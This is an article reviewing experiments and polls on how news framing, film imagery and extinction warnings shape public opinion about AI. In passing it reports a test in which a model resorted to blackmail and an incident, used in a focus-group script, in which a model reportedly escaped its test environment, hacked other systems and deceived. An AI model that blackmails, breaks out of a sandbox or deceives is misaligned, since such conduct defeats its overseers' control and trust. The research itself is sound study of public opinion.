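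Horowitz answered that he had left out scenarios in which the weapons were clearly worse because Carpenter had already shown that most people opposed them. He wanted to know how firm that opposition was, and strongly suspected that an unfavorable scenario would increase it. He agreed that someone should test this. Carpenter is right that an unprompted answer is a better measure of what people already think. But most people know little about autonomous weapons, as Horowitz argued, and they will form their opinions while politicians, campaigners and reporters are making claims about the weapons. Neither of them tested a story about a weapon that attacks its own side, like Hamilton's drone story, which later made front pages.

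Opposition to lethal autonomous weapons extends beyond the United States. In an Ipsos poll of 26 countries commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 61 percent of respondents opposed these weapons and 22 percent supported them (Human Rights Watch, 2019). However, all these results concern weapons, not misaligned optimization.

### Skynet and Ultron beside a sentence of text

The most direct test of film images is about AI in general. Bingaman and colleagues ran it in a nationally representative online survey of 1,936 American adults from 17 to 27 March 2020. Everyone first read a definition of AI, which ended by saying that people sometimes describe it as computers "being able to think for themselves".

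Each respondent then received one of four texts:

- no further text;
- a social progress sentence, saying that AI can "make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems";
- a Pandora's box sentence, saying that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity";
- both sentences, in random order.

The researchers took the wording from recent news stories, and the end of the Pandora's box sentence closely resembles what Hawking told the BBC in 2014.

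Separately, each respondent saw either no pictures or one of three sets. One set showed an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Another showed two friendly-looking humanoid robots, and the third showed the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the robot villain of an *Avengers* film. Combining the four texts with the four picture options gave 16 groups of about 120 people each.

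Respondents then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it with public money, and banning it altogether. Bingaman and colleagues reversed the scores for the ban and averaged the three answers into a scale from 0 to 4, on which 2 is neutral. Average support was 2.59 with the hopeful sentence, 2.55 with both, 2.50 with neither and 2.41 with the warning. Only the gap of 0.18 between the hopeful sentence and the warning was statistically significant, so neither sentence alone changed support significantly compared with showing neither.

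The pictures had no significant effect on their own, but they did interact with the text, meaning that a picture's effect depended on the words beside it. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a Terminator picture lowered support by 0.2 beside a warning and raised it by 0.2 beside a hopeful sentence, its average effect would be zero even though it changed support in both cases.

Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the hopeful sentence and saw the speaker and the Siri logo. It was lowest, at 2.22, among those who read the warning and saw Skynet and Ultron. This gap can't be attributed to the film villains alone, because the two groups differed in both text and pictures. The change of text accounts for 0.18 of the 0.48 on average. The rest reflects a mixture of the pictures, how they combined with the text, and chance. The highest and lowest of 16 groups would typically differ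 by about 0.3 even if neither text nor pictures had any effect. Isolating the effect of the pictures would require comparing people who read the same sentence with and without the villains.

Every group was at least slightly favorable toward AI on average, including people who had just read a text saying AI could end humanity, shown with a picture of a Terminator.

Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people knew too little about AI to draw a conclusion from a picture alone, and that they used a matching sentence to interpret it. This is plausible, and it matters for newspapers because their pictures always come with words. An editor who puts a Terminator above a headline about the end of mankind is using the combination that produced the lowest support. The researchers also mention in a footnote that the pictures affected men and women differently. As with Young and Carpenter's science fiction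 fans, a small average effect may hide stronger reactions in particular groups.

### A news article and a classroom of students

One sentence is very little exposure to news. Obozintsev (2018) tested a longer text in *From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis at the University of Delaware, by editing a New York Times article about software that recognizes human emotions into four versions. One described benefits, such as better medical treatment. Another described dangers, such as insurers charging more when a customer seems depressed. A third contained both, and the last contained only the introduction. Each of 176 students read one version and answered questions about AI.

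The only statistically significant result was that students who read about both benefits and dangers felt more hopeful and enthusiastic than the separate effects of each would predict. Obozintsev thought that readers may find an article more believable about the benefits if it also describes the dangers. That could be true, but the thesis reports about three dozen statistical tests, and one or two would normally be significant by chance.

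Obozintsev asked the students what came to mind when they heard or read about AI. Whichever version of the article they had received, most wrote about a threat to humanity, with answers such as "Robot apocalypse", "Robots taking over the world" and "Skynet / The Terminator movies". Nothing in the article, which was about emotion software, had suggested any of this. Obozintsev did not check that the students had read it, so some may have skipped to the questions, but either way they already associated AI with dangerous robots. This may help explain why showing people another robot has so little effect.

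Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, examined these mental pictures directly by interviewing 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest, half before ChatGPT's release and half after. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, and asked separately what the student actually expected. Students described the bad futures easily and in detail, often with *The Terminator* as the first image. About a third of the students just named a film ("Like the Matrix!") and relied on the interviewer to know the rest. Their descriptions of good futures were brief and vague, with better hospitals and schools but little about how people would live.

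The students did not usually expect the films to come true, though they thought milder versions of the problems might. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction, so people do not have to be fans to use its images. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed a small group of young, educated city dwellers and did not run an experiment, so they cannot show that the films caused the difference. But their interviews suggest an effect that a question about support for AI would not detect. A person may be calm about AI and still be able to picture its dangers only as a war against robots, which does not help them understand how a pump could leave a town without water.

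### Human-like wording and a packet about catastrophe

Heikkilä complained that journalists feed AI hype by describing the technology in human terms. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such wording changed the views of 815 Americans with no background in computing. They answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, and then answered again. Respondents had to get at least seven of nine questions about the articles right, which makes this a much stronger test than showing people one sentence or an article with no questions about it.

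Four groups read neutral explanations of AI, two about chatbots and similar language models and two about the systems that recommend films and products. For each subject, one version used human-like language and the other avoided it. For example, one version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". When Hou and colleagues combined the two subjects, the evidence favored no effect of the wording on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, which was about whether AI could match human teachers.

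A fifth group of 97 people read a packet the researchers called "Doomsday." It contained excerpts from the Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic risks, The New York Times' report on Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of the blackmail test. The overview explains most of the technical argument, including why goals are hard to specify and why a system may seek power.

This packet did change people's views. On a five-point scale, their rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, and their confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. Hou and colleagues found the result for loss of control inconclusive, but they may have underestimated the effect because they compared each group's answers before and after reading, and the later statements about control were more extreme. For example, before reading, people judged whether AI can influence opinions,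 and afterwards they judged whether humans might be unable to turn it off. Agreement therefore dropped in every group, as the table of average scores shows.

| What people read | AI's effect on society, before and after | Loss of control, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 2.20, 2.33 | 3.17, 2.88 |
| Language models, neutral wording | 1.84, 1.97 | 3.23, 2.81 |
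| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 2.13, 2.23 | 3.19, 2.44 |
| Recommendation systems, neutral wording | 2.05, 2.09 | 3.18, 2.49 |
| Doomsday packet | 2.25, 1.85 | 3.21, 3.07 |

Agreement fell least among people who had read the packet, and they ended up the most worried about losing control. All five groups had started at nearly the same level, so the packet probably increased this worry.

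It is harder to tell which part of the packet changed readers' answers, because they got an explanation, a famous scientist's regret, a striking story about blackmail, Hinton's fear of "killer robots" and the overview's warning that AI might "go rogue" all at once. People who answer the same question before and after a frightening text can also guess how the researchers expect their answers to change. The comparison with the other packets is also an unfair test of wording against content, because the human-like wording was mild. Hou and colleagues did not test words such as "sinister" or "sociopathic", which reporters used in 2014 and 2015.

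After reading the packet, people also described a conversation with a chatbot in more human terms. So even a text explaining how a system can do harm without hatred may leave readers thinking of the system a little more as a person.

### From a survey to a newspaper

All of these experiments exposed participants only once and recorded their answers immediately. Newspaper readers saw similar headlines for days in July 2015 and May 2023, and people who follow the news have seen them for more than a decade. Repetition could strengthen the effect, or people could stop noticing the headlines. Bingaman and colleagues and Hou and colleagues both call for research on repeated exposure. The experiments also tested only Americans. Bingaman, Obozintsev, and Young and Carpenter all collected their answers before ChatGPT's release, when few people had used a system that could hold a conversation.

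A more serious limit is that the studies asked respondents whether they supported AI or a ban on weapons, and a fall in support can mean that people understood a real danger or believed in a fictional one. Hou and colleagues came closest to checking understanding, with a reading test that left 97 of the 100 people who received the Doomsday packet in the analysis. But only two of the test's nine questions were about how a system might go wrong, so a reader could get both wrong and still pass. Researchers could test understanding directly by giving people the same article about misaligned optimization with a picture of the Terminator, a plain picture or no picture, and asking them a week later to explain why the system was dangerous.

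Respondents also see whatever the researchers show them, while newspaper readers choose what to read. A killer robot in the text or picture might not change the opinions of people who read a story, but it could still affect how many people read it or whether an editor prints it. Carpenter's research supports the last possibility, because she thought the words "killer robots" seemed to affect how the media covered the campaign.

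## Experiments on extinction messages

In the spring of 2023, newspapers reported the claim that AI might kill everyone. Researchers have since tested how that claim affects people, measuring three outcomes that arguments about the coverage often conflate. Concern is how likely or serious a person thinks a danger is. Support for regulation is whether the person favors a rule against it. Willingness to act is whether the person would make some effort to address it, such as signing a petition or writing to a politician. A person could fear AI and favor a law to regulate it, yet be unwilling to do either.

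Extinction messages have raised concern wherever researchers compared it before and after the message or against a control group. Support for a pause in AI development also rose in the only set of tests that measured it. There is very little evidence that such messages lead people to act.

### Do extinction headlines distract from present harms?

Nature's June 2023 editorial relied on the distraction hypothesis. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it in three experiments on 10,800 members of the public. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses in advance. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice.

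Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risks from AI. A second group read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of The New York Times so that any difference between the groups would come from the subject and not the writing. The rewriting also removed the more sensational wording of headlines from 2015 and 2023, so the experiments can't show whether a killer-robot headline would have a different effect from a sober one.

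The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. People still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing the immediate harms. They judged the two kinds of harm about equally serious if they happened.

If the distraction hypothesis held for individual readers, the extinction headlines should also have lowered their ratings of immediate harms. The table gives those ratings.

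| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
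| Their impact if they happen (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | under 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Their impact if they happen (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. But Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and even if no headline had any effect, about three of 69 tests would fall below 0.05 by chance (69 × 0.05 = 3.45). Adjusted p-values correct for this by raising each p-value to account for the number of tests. The simplest method multiplies the p-value by that number, so a p-value of 0.002 among 25 tests becomes 0.05. Other methods are less strict, but all of them require stronger evidence when there are many tests.

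Study 2's fall of 0.42 fits poorly with the paper's title. It is clearly significant before the adjustment, and afterwards its p-value is 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05. That is nearly as strong as a result of 0.049. Taken alone, the fall is fairly good evidence that people who had read about extinction thought AI's present harms would matter less.

Study 3, though, repeated the question with more people and had each of them rate every harm on the list, whereas Study 2 had given each person only one, chosen at random. This time the rating rose by 0.11. Judging by the published figures, the margin of error in Study 3 is about 0.3 either way, so a true fall of 0.42 is hard to reconcile with that result, although a small fall is still possible. The only change in the table that is clearly significant after adjustment is in Study 1, where the extinction headlines had the opposite effect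 to distraction and made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harms.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical analysis of survey answers, reports that people who fear uncontrollable AI also tend to worry about misinformation and think there is too little regulation. This is only a correlation, and people who fear one danger from AI may be more inclined to fear others. Still, worrying about one danger does not seem to reduce worry about others.

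However, a rating scale cannot detect every kind of distraction. Someone can rate both extinction and biased hiring software 8 out of 10, but newspapers have limited front-page space and ministers have limited time. A government could therefore neglect present harms even if the public cared about them as much as ever. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether extinction headlines make individual readers care less about present harms, and on the whole they don't.

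In their earlier experiments, they also asked people about signing a petition for responsible AI development and about AI policies. The main text of their article reports results only for capability, likelihood and impact, all forms of concern.

### Real news items, before and after

The Existential Risk Observatory, which wants the public to know more about existential risks, tested real articles and videos. In its first study, 500 Americans and Dutch people answered questions before and after reading one article or watching one video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next hundred years rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. One of the most effective items was a CNN video about Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race, although Hawking had not explained how a machine's goals could go wrong.

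In April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter, the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans, 50 for each of seven items. The table shows how much the average answers rose.

| News item | Concern (0–10 scale) | Estimated chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on how to stop AI "going rogue" | 1.5 | about 8 points |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on the pause | 1.5 | 9 points |
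| CNBC, Gary Marcus on the pause | 1.3 | 9 points |
| TIME, Yudkowsky's article | 1.3 | 11 points |
| TIME, article by Barten and Yampolskiy | 1.3 | about 4 points |
| Fox News, article on Hinton | 0.9 | about 4 points |
| Fox News, video of the White House briefing | 0.7 | about 8 points |

The Observatory attributed the differences to trust. More than 80 percent of participants had at least some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and TIME, compared with 55 and 62 percent in the two Fox News groups. That may be right, but the items also differ in length, argument and speaker. With only 50 people per item, small gaps mean little. For example, AI moved onto or up the list of possible causes of extinction for 52 percent of The Economist's readers and 48 percent of Yudkowsky's, a difference of two people.

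Two of the items were about Yudkowsky. The Fox News video covered Doocy's question at the White House, which passed on Yudkowsky's prediction without his reasons, while the TIME article gave both. The article raised concern by nearly twice as much as the video, but the video raised estimates of the chance of extinction almost as much as the article did. A prediction alone may be enough to change people's estimates, while an explanation may do more to make them worry, though the samples are too small to establish this.

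A more serious weakness is that neither study had a control group. Participants could guess which way the researchers expected their answers to move. This was also true of Hou and colleagues' catastrophe packet, but the researchers there could compare it with four other packets. A commenter on the Observatory's first study said that people on Prolific, the website where the study recruited its participants, are more liberal and better educated than the public. Hoes and Gilardi also recruited there but balanced their samples by ideology. They too found that concern rose, and they had a control group, so some of the Observatory's effect is probably real.

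Before showing people anything, the Observatory asked them to name three events that could cause human extinction in the next century. In December 2022, 6.9 percent mentioned AI, and in April 2023, 12.3 percent did. These percentages match 24 and 43 people out of 350. The Observatory overstated the increase as "a growth of 178 percent". The later figure is 178 percent of the earlier one, so the growth is 78 percent. Even after ChatGPT and the pause letter, about seven people in eight did not mention AI.

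*Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI*, Existential Risk Observatory's second post on the April surveys, reports on support for a moratorium. It gives the number of participants as 300, not 350. People said whether AI laboratories should make the six-month pause demanded in the pause letter, and whether the government should force them to if they refused.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
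| Laboratories should pause: yes | 24% | 39% |
| Laboratories should pause: yes or maybe | 61% | 73% |
| Government should enforce it: yes | 22% | 35% |
| Government should enforce it: yes or maybe | 56% | 69% |

A rise of 15 points is large for one article or video, but most people still did not say yes. Support for a pause by the laboratories was highest, at 54 percent, among those who saw the CNN and CNBC items. In both items, an expert argues for the same measure that the survey then asked about. Readers may therefore need to hear the remedy, the last of the six points in the comparison, before their worry turns into support for a particular rule. The Fox News items had little effect, and the share saying yes fell in one Fox News group.

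The Observatory also asked people how likely they would be to vote in a referendum on a pause, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average rose by 1.5 points for the CNN item and for Yudkowsky's article, and by 0.1 for Fox News' article on Hinton. This question was the closest the Observatory came to measuring action, but saying that one would vote in a hypothetical referendum requires no commitment.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports polls of an audience before and after it heard the argument at length. The event was a March 2026 talk at Harvard by Soares, the co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered both polls.

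After an hour-long talk on extinction risk, attendees raised their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies carry on unimpeded, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The share agreeing with the wording of the 2023 extinction statement rose from 93 to 96 percent. The talk moved estimates by about as much as a single news item did in the Observatory's studies. But the attendees had chosen to come, and they were already far more worried than the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, whose median estimate was 5 percent. Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 attendees who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Like the Observatory's work, the study had no control group. The speaker was also one of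 the researchers.

### Support for particular rules

In a May 2024 experiment, just over 3,000 Americans either read a mock news story of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, read one on its risks, or, as a control group, answered the questions without reading a story. The stories covered jobs, health care, public safety and education. Neither was about extinction, so the experiment is evidence about worrying AI news in general.

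On seven-point scales, the story about risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points and their support for developing it by 0.67. It raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by only 0.21. The story about benefits raised expectations by 0.40 and left opinions on regulation where they were. These effects are larger than those Bingaman and colleagues got from a single sentence, probably because the text was longer and made several points. (The published results give the same pair of figures for support for development and for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error.)

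Concern therefore changed almost four times as much as support for regulation did. This is likely partly because most people favor regulation before they read anything, which leaves less room for support to rise. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025, and found strong support for regulating AI in all seven countries.

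They also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people saw pairs of invented proposals and chose one from each. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, put either the government or technology firms in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to measure how much each one mattered. A proposal aimed at safety was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one aimed at innovation. The other two features made about a quarter as much difference.

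Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally cared more about safety than others did. This doesn't show that frightening people would increase their support for safety rules, because those beliefs were not assigned at random and the people who worried more may have differed in other ways too. Respondents read balanced descriptions of AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, with no extinction message. The results are also discouraging for supporters of a worldwide ban, since respondents in the United States had no clear preference between national and international rules, and those in China preferred national ones.

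People can support AI rules without fearing extinction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held that July and August, in which liberal and conservative men and women reacted to scripts about AI. Whether or not they worried about catastrophe, participants supported six specific policies, including government tests of AI systems, a duty to report worrying incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives preferred such specific measures to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy. Focus groups can't give reliable national percentages.

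The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) focuses on present harms. Between July 2022 and March 2023, this American communications think tank tested short messages on 7,867 adults in three experiments, each with a control group. The messages covered topics such as biased data, civil rights and corporate power, and none concerned extinction. Participants also rated policies, such as letting citizens sue over harmful AI products. But the results FrameWorks presents in support of its advice are about understanding, so they don't show whether a message about bias wins more support for rules than a message about extinction.

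One of the FrameWorks findings bears directly on the first of the six points, that people set the goal. Participants who read that people choose the data, design the system, check the results and put them to use were about 4 to 6 percent less inclined than the control group to think that AI doesn't need humans. In a smaller pilot survey, defining AI as a process for finding patterns in data made people less likely to describe it as sentient. A sentence or two on who built the system seems to help somewhat, and is short enough to fit in a news story.

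### Which messages people say would move them

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

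This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose, so they can't give every message a high mark as they often do with ratings. A message that people pick as best and worst equally often scores about zero. Jobs was the strongest theme, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

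The result is clear, but the test ranked messages against one another, so one had to come last even if all 18 would work. It had no control group, and nobody signed or sent anything. Each theme also had only three messages, so one could strongly affect its score. Without an unpopular message about a chatbot as therapist, the mental health theme would have scored about zero instead of below it. Three different extinction messages might have done better or worse.

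The researchers also had a professional interest in the answer. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and their paper is a plan for a campaign. That is no reason to reject the data, since they want to reduce catastrophic risk and would presumably have been glad to find that people respond to messages about it. But they set out to find which messages campaigners should use, not how newspaper stories affect readers.

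The researchers' own focus groups raise a doubt about job loss, the theme that ranked first for moving people to act. Participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the threat with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The message could therefore lead people to retrain rather than take political action.

In a focus group, Engagious found that a message about AI catastrophe was more persuasive when it described a real incident instead of citing warnings. The first script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second script replaced them with an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many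 were horrified. Engagious reports that it made the risk seem real to participants, when it had previously seemed like conjecture.

Other things also changed between the rounds, including an argument about present harms, so the incident may not fully explain the results. The new script admitted that the subject sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning *2001*, *I, Robot*, *The Terminator* and several other films. As skluug would have predicted, the films did not stop people from taking the risk seriously in this setting. Participants had already heard that the incident had happened, and the films gave them something to compare it with.

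Scripts, like news reports, need to describe test conditions carefully. A script that describes a model as having "escaped" but omits the instructions its developers gave it could persuade people of something false.

### Why many can worry and few act

The Observatory's readers became more worried, while Trippenbach and colleagues' respondents ranked extinction last. Both findings can be true, because several things have to happen before someone who is worried about a danger writes a letter about it.

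An experiment that measures concern and one that measures mobilization can rank the same two stories in opposite orders, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 people read a story about extinction, and the number who are worried rises from 300 to 400. If one worried person in five puts AI among the few issues worth any effort, and one in ten of those people writes to a politician, the story produces two more letters. A story about jobs might worry only 60 more people, but if half of them thought the subject worth some effort, and one in ten of those wrote, it would produce three more.

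Most people who are not persuaded by extinction messages probably object to the priority given to AI risk. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59 percent of the public agreed with the extinction statement and 26 percent disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36 percent said that other problems were more important, and many named climate change. They had not necessarily rejected the argument. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a five-country survey in which unprompted respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

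The researchers offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages are weak: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unrelated to their own experience. The last seems the most plausible here, because most people know somebody who has lost a job but nobody has experience with a superintelligence. The researchers took all three reasons from work on other subjects, however, and acknowledge that no experiment has shown that they explain how people respond to messages about AI.

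They also discuss an obvious counterexample in a footnote. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion even though it was about mass death. They answer that Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War were still within living memory. If so, a threat of extinction can mobilize people once they have seen something like it, and the Hugging Face script may have worked for a similar reason.

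Search records measure behavior more directly than surveys do. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the extinction statement came out, but the increase started from almost nothing and did not last. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much higher in August 2025, after news reports about a 16-year-old who had died, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. The researchers acknowledge that search data are volatile and may not predict lasting action.

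Worried readers also need something they can do. The extinction statement asked only for a "global priority", which is a job for governments, so readers who wanted to help would have had to work out how. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,730 people in Germany, in which those who read an article about AI's progress trusted AI more than those who read about its risks. Some people may respond as customers, who can stop using a chatbot they no longer trust and feel that the matter is settled.

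Trippenbach and colleagues propose starting with the harms people already care about. They expect anger over children and jobs to produce safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which could later apply to catastrophic risks. This is roughly the reverse of the distraction hypothesis, because present harms would draw attention toward future ones. They compare it to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into "the environment", but warn that it may not happen by itself. Politicians could stop at parental controls and age limits on chatbots, which would not address the danger of AI systems with badly written objectives.

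## Opinion surveys before and after the coverage waves

In those experiments, people answered questions minutes after reading one message. Tracking opinion over years of coverage requires surveys in which a pollster asked the same question more than once. According to the research site Our World in Data, such data on AI is rare because most pollsters ask only once. The few series that exist show that many Americans were already worried about extinction before the warnings of 2023, and that the worry has gone up and down since.

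### Fear of extinction and general concern

Monmouth University (2023) compares opinion over the longest period. Its pollsters telephoned 1,005 American adults at the start of April 2015, between that year's two open letters, and another 805 in late January 2023, two months before the pause letter. Both times they asked how worried people were that intelligent machines could threaten the existence of the human race. The share who were very or somewhat worried rose from 44 to 55 percent. With samples of this size, chance could account for a change of about six or seven points, so the 11-point rise is probably real.

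Over the same eight years, the share who expected AI to do society more harm than good hardly moved, from 42 to 41 percent. When another firm asked the same question in 1987, the share was 39 percent. In both Monmouth University surveys, people who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried about extinction as people who had heard little or nothing. In 2015, 44 percent of those who had heard a lot were worried, compared with 42 percent of those who had heard a little and 47 percent of those who had heard nothing.

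YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you* (2023) found that 46 percent of 20,810 Americans surveyed on 3 April 2023, five days after the pause letter came out, were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. YouGov found 43 percent that November and, according to the business site MarketingProfs, 36 percent in December 2024. YouGov (2025) reported a rise from 37 percent in March 2025 to 43 percent in June.

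YouGov has asked Britons since 2016 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023), published shortly after the extinction statement, reports that 17 percent chose robots or AI, up from 5 percent in 2016.

Other pollsters ask about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) tracks whether Americans feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and Gallup (2026) asks whether they think it does more harm than good.

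| Question | Spring 2015, between the two letters | 2016 to January 2023 | Since the pause letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried that AI could threaten human existence (Monmouth University, US) | 44% | 55% (Jan 2023) | Not asked |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov, US) | Not asked | Not asked | 46% (Apr 2023), 43% (Nov 2023), 36% (Dec 2024), 37% (Mar 2025), 43% (Jun 2025) |
| AI among three likeliest causes of extinction (YouGov, Britain) | Not asked | 5% (2016), 7% (Feb 2022) | 17% (mid-2023) |
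| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center, US) | Not asked | 37% (Nov 2021), 38% (Dec 2022) | 52% (Aug 2023), 51% (Aug 2024), 50% (Jun 2025), 52% (Jun 2026) |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup, US) | Not asked | Not asked | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |

Pew's figure for concern about AI rose 14 points in less than eight months and has stayed level for three years, but the trend differs by age. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that concern is still rising among people under 30, while most of the increase among older people came by 2023.

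### Four percent or 61 percent

Newspapers often print an alarming percentage from a single survey, but the figure depends heavily on the question asked. In April and May 2023, pollsters asked Americans in several ways about AI and the fate of humanity. The Reuters/Ipsos result comes from HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity*, and the last three rows of the table come from a poll by Rethink Priorities (2023).

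| What people said | Share |
|---|---|
| AI poses risks to humanity (Reuters/Ipsos) | 61% |
| They are concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% |
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years (Rethink Priorities) | 22% |
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years (Rethink Priorities) | 9% |
| AI is the most likely cause of extinction (Rethink Priorities) | 4% |

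These answers are compatible, because "risks to humanity" can include lost jobs and fake videos, and a person who thinks extinction is very unlikely may still be very concerned about it. A reporter who compared the 46 percent with the 61 percent would wrongly conclude that fear had risen sharply in a month.

In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) found that 53 percent thought AI was likely to "destroy humanity". Four months earlier, YouGov had found 43 percent concerned about the end of the human race, but that was a different question, so the two figures cannot be read as a rise in concern. The 53 percent also did not necessarily have a worked-out view. According to Android Central (2025), 61 percent in the same survey thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least 14 percent of respondents thought both were likely. A machine could destroy people without being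 more intelligent than they are, but Bostrom, Hinton and Yudkowsky have warned about machines that are more intelligent.

### What the timing can rule out

The warnings of spring 2023 and the spread of ChatGPT both fell between Pew's December 2022 and August 2023 surveys, so either could have contributed to the 14-point jump. ChatGPT was two weeks old at the time of the December survey. More people have tried chatbots every year since, and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about half of American adults use them. Using chatbots could make people's opinion of AI better or worse. In YouGov's June 2025 survey, 51 percent of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society and 27 percent expected it to be bad, but people who like AI are also more likely to use it.

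Pew's 2021 question described "artificial intelligence computer programs" that learn human tasks, while its later questions use only the term AI. Pew also surveyed people only online until mid-2024, and now interviews some by telephone. These changes cannot explain the jump, which came between two online surveys with the same wording, but they make small shifts elsewhere in the series hard to interpret.

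YouGov's British surveys give clearer evidence of a news effect for nuclear war than for AI. In January 2022, 43 percent of Britons named nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction. Russia invaded Ukraine a month later, and YouGov asked again within weeks. The figure had risen to 61 percent, while those for all other causes were effectively unchanged. Coincidence is unlikely because the event was sudden, the surveys were close together and only one answer changed. For AI, the surveys were 15 months apart, and both ChatGPT's release and the warnings came in that period. AI was again the only cause that rose, so something about AI was responsible, but the surveys can't separate the effect of the technology from the effect of news about it.

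In January 2023, before any of that year's warnings, 55 percent of Monmouth's respondents already feared extinction from AI, so the warnings did not create that fear. Constant coverage did not push it steadily upward either. YouGov's figure fell by ten points in the 20 months after April 2023, although newspapers were publishing far more about AI than before ChatGPT. If the spring warnings raised worry, some of the effect wore off, or something else offset it.

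The 2025 stories about blackmail were also followed by little change in the polls. Concern about extinction rose six points between March and June of that year, and Anthropic's test was in the headlines in May. But six points is barely more than chance allows with samples of about 1,100, and the share expecting AI to harm society had already risen from 34 to 40 percent before March. On a broader question, YouGov found in March 2025 that 54 percent of Americans felt cautious about advances in AI and 47 percent felt concerned. YouGov's *AI* (2026) reports the same two figures a year later.

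Pollsters could still have missed a brief effect. YouGov first asked Americans its extinction question after the pause letter came out, and Monmouth conducted its 2015 survey after Hawking's BBC interview and the January letter, so neither has an earlier result for comparison.

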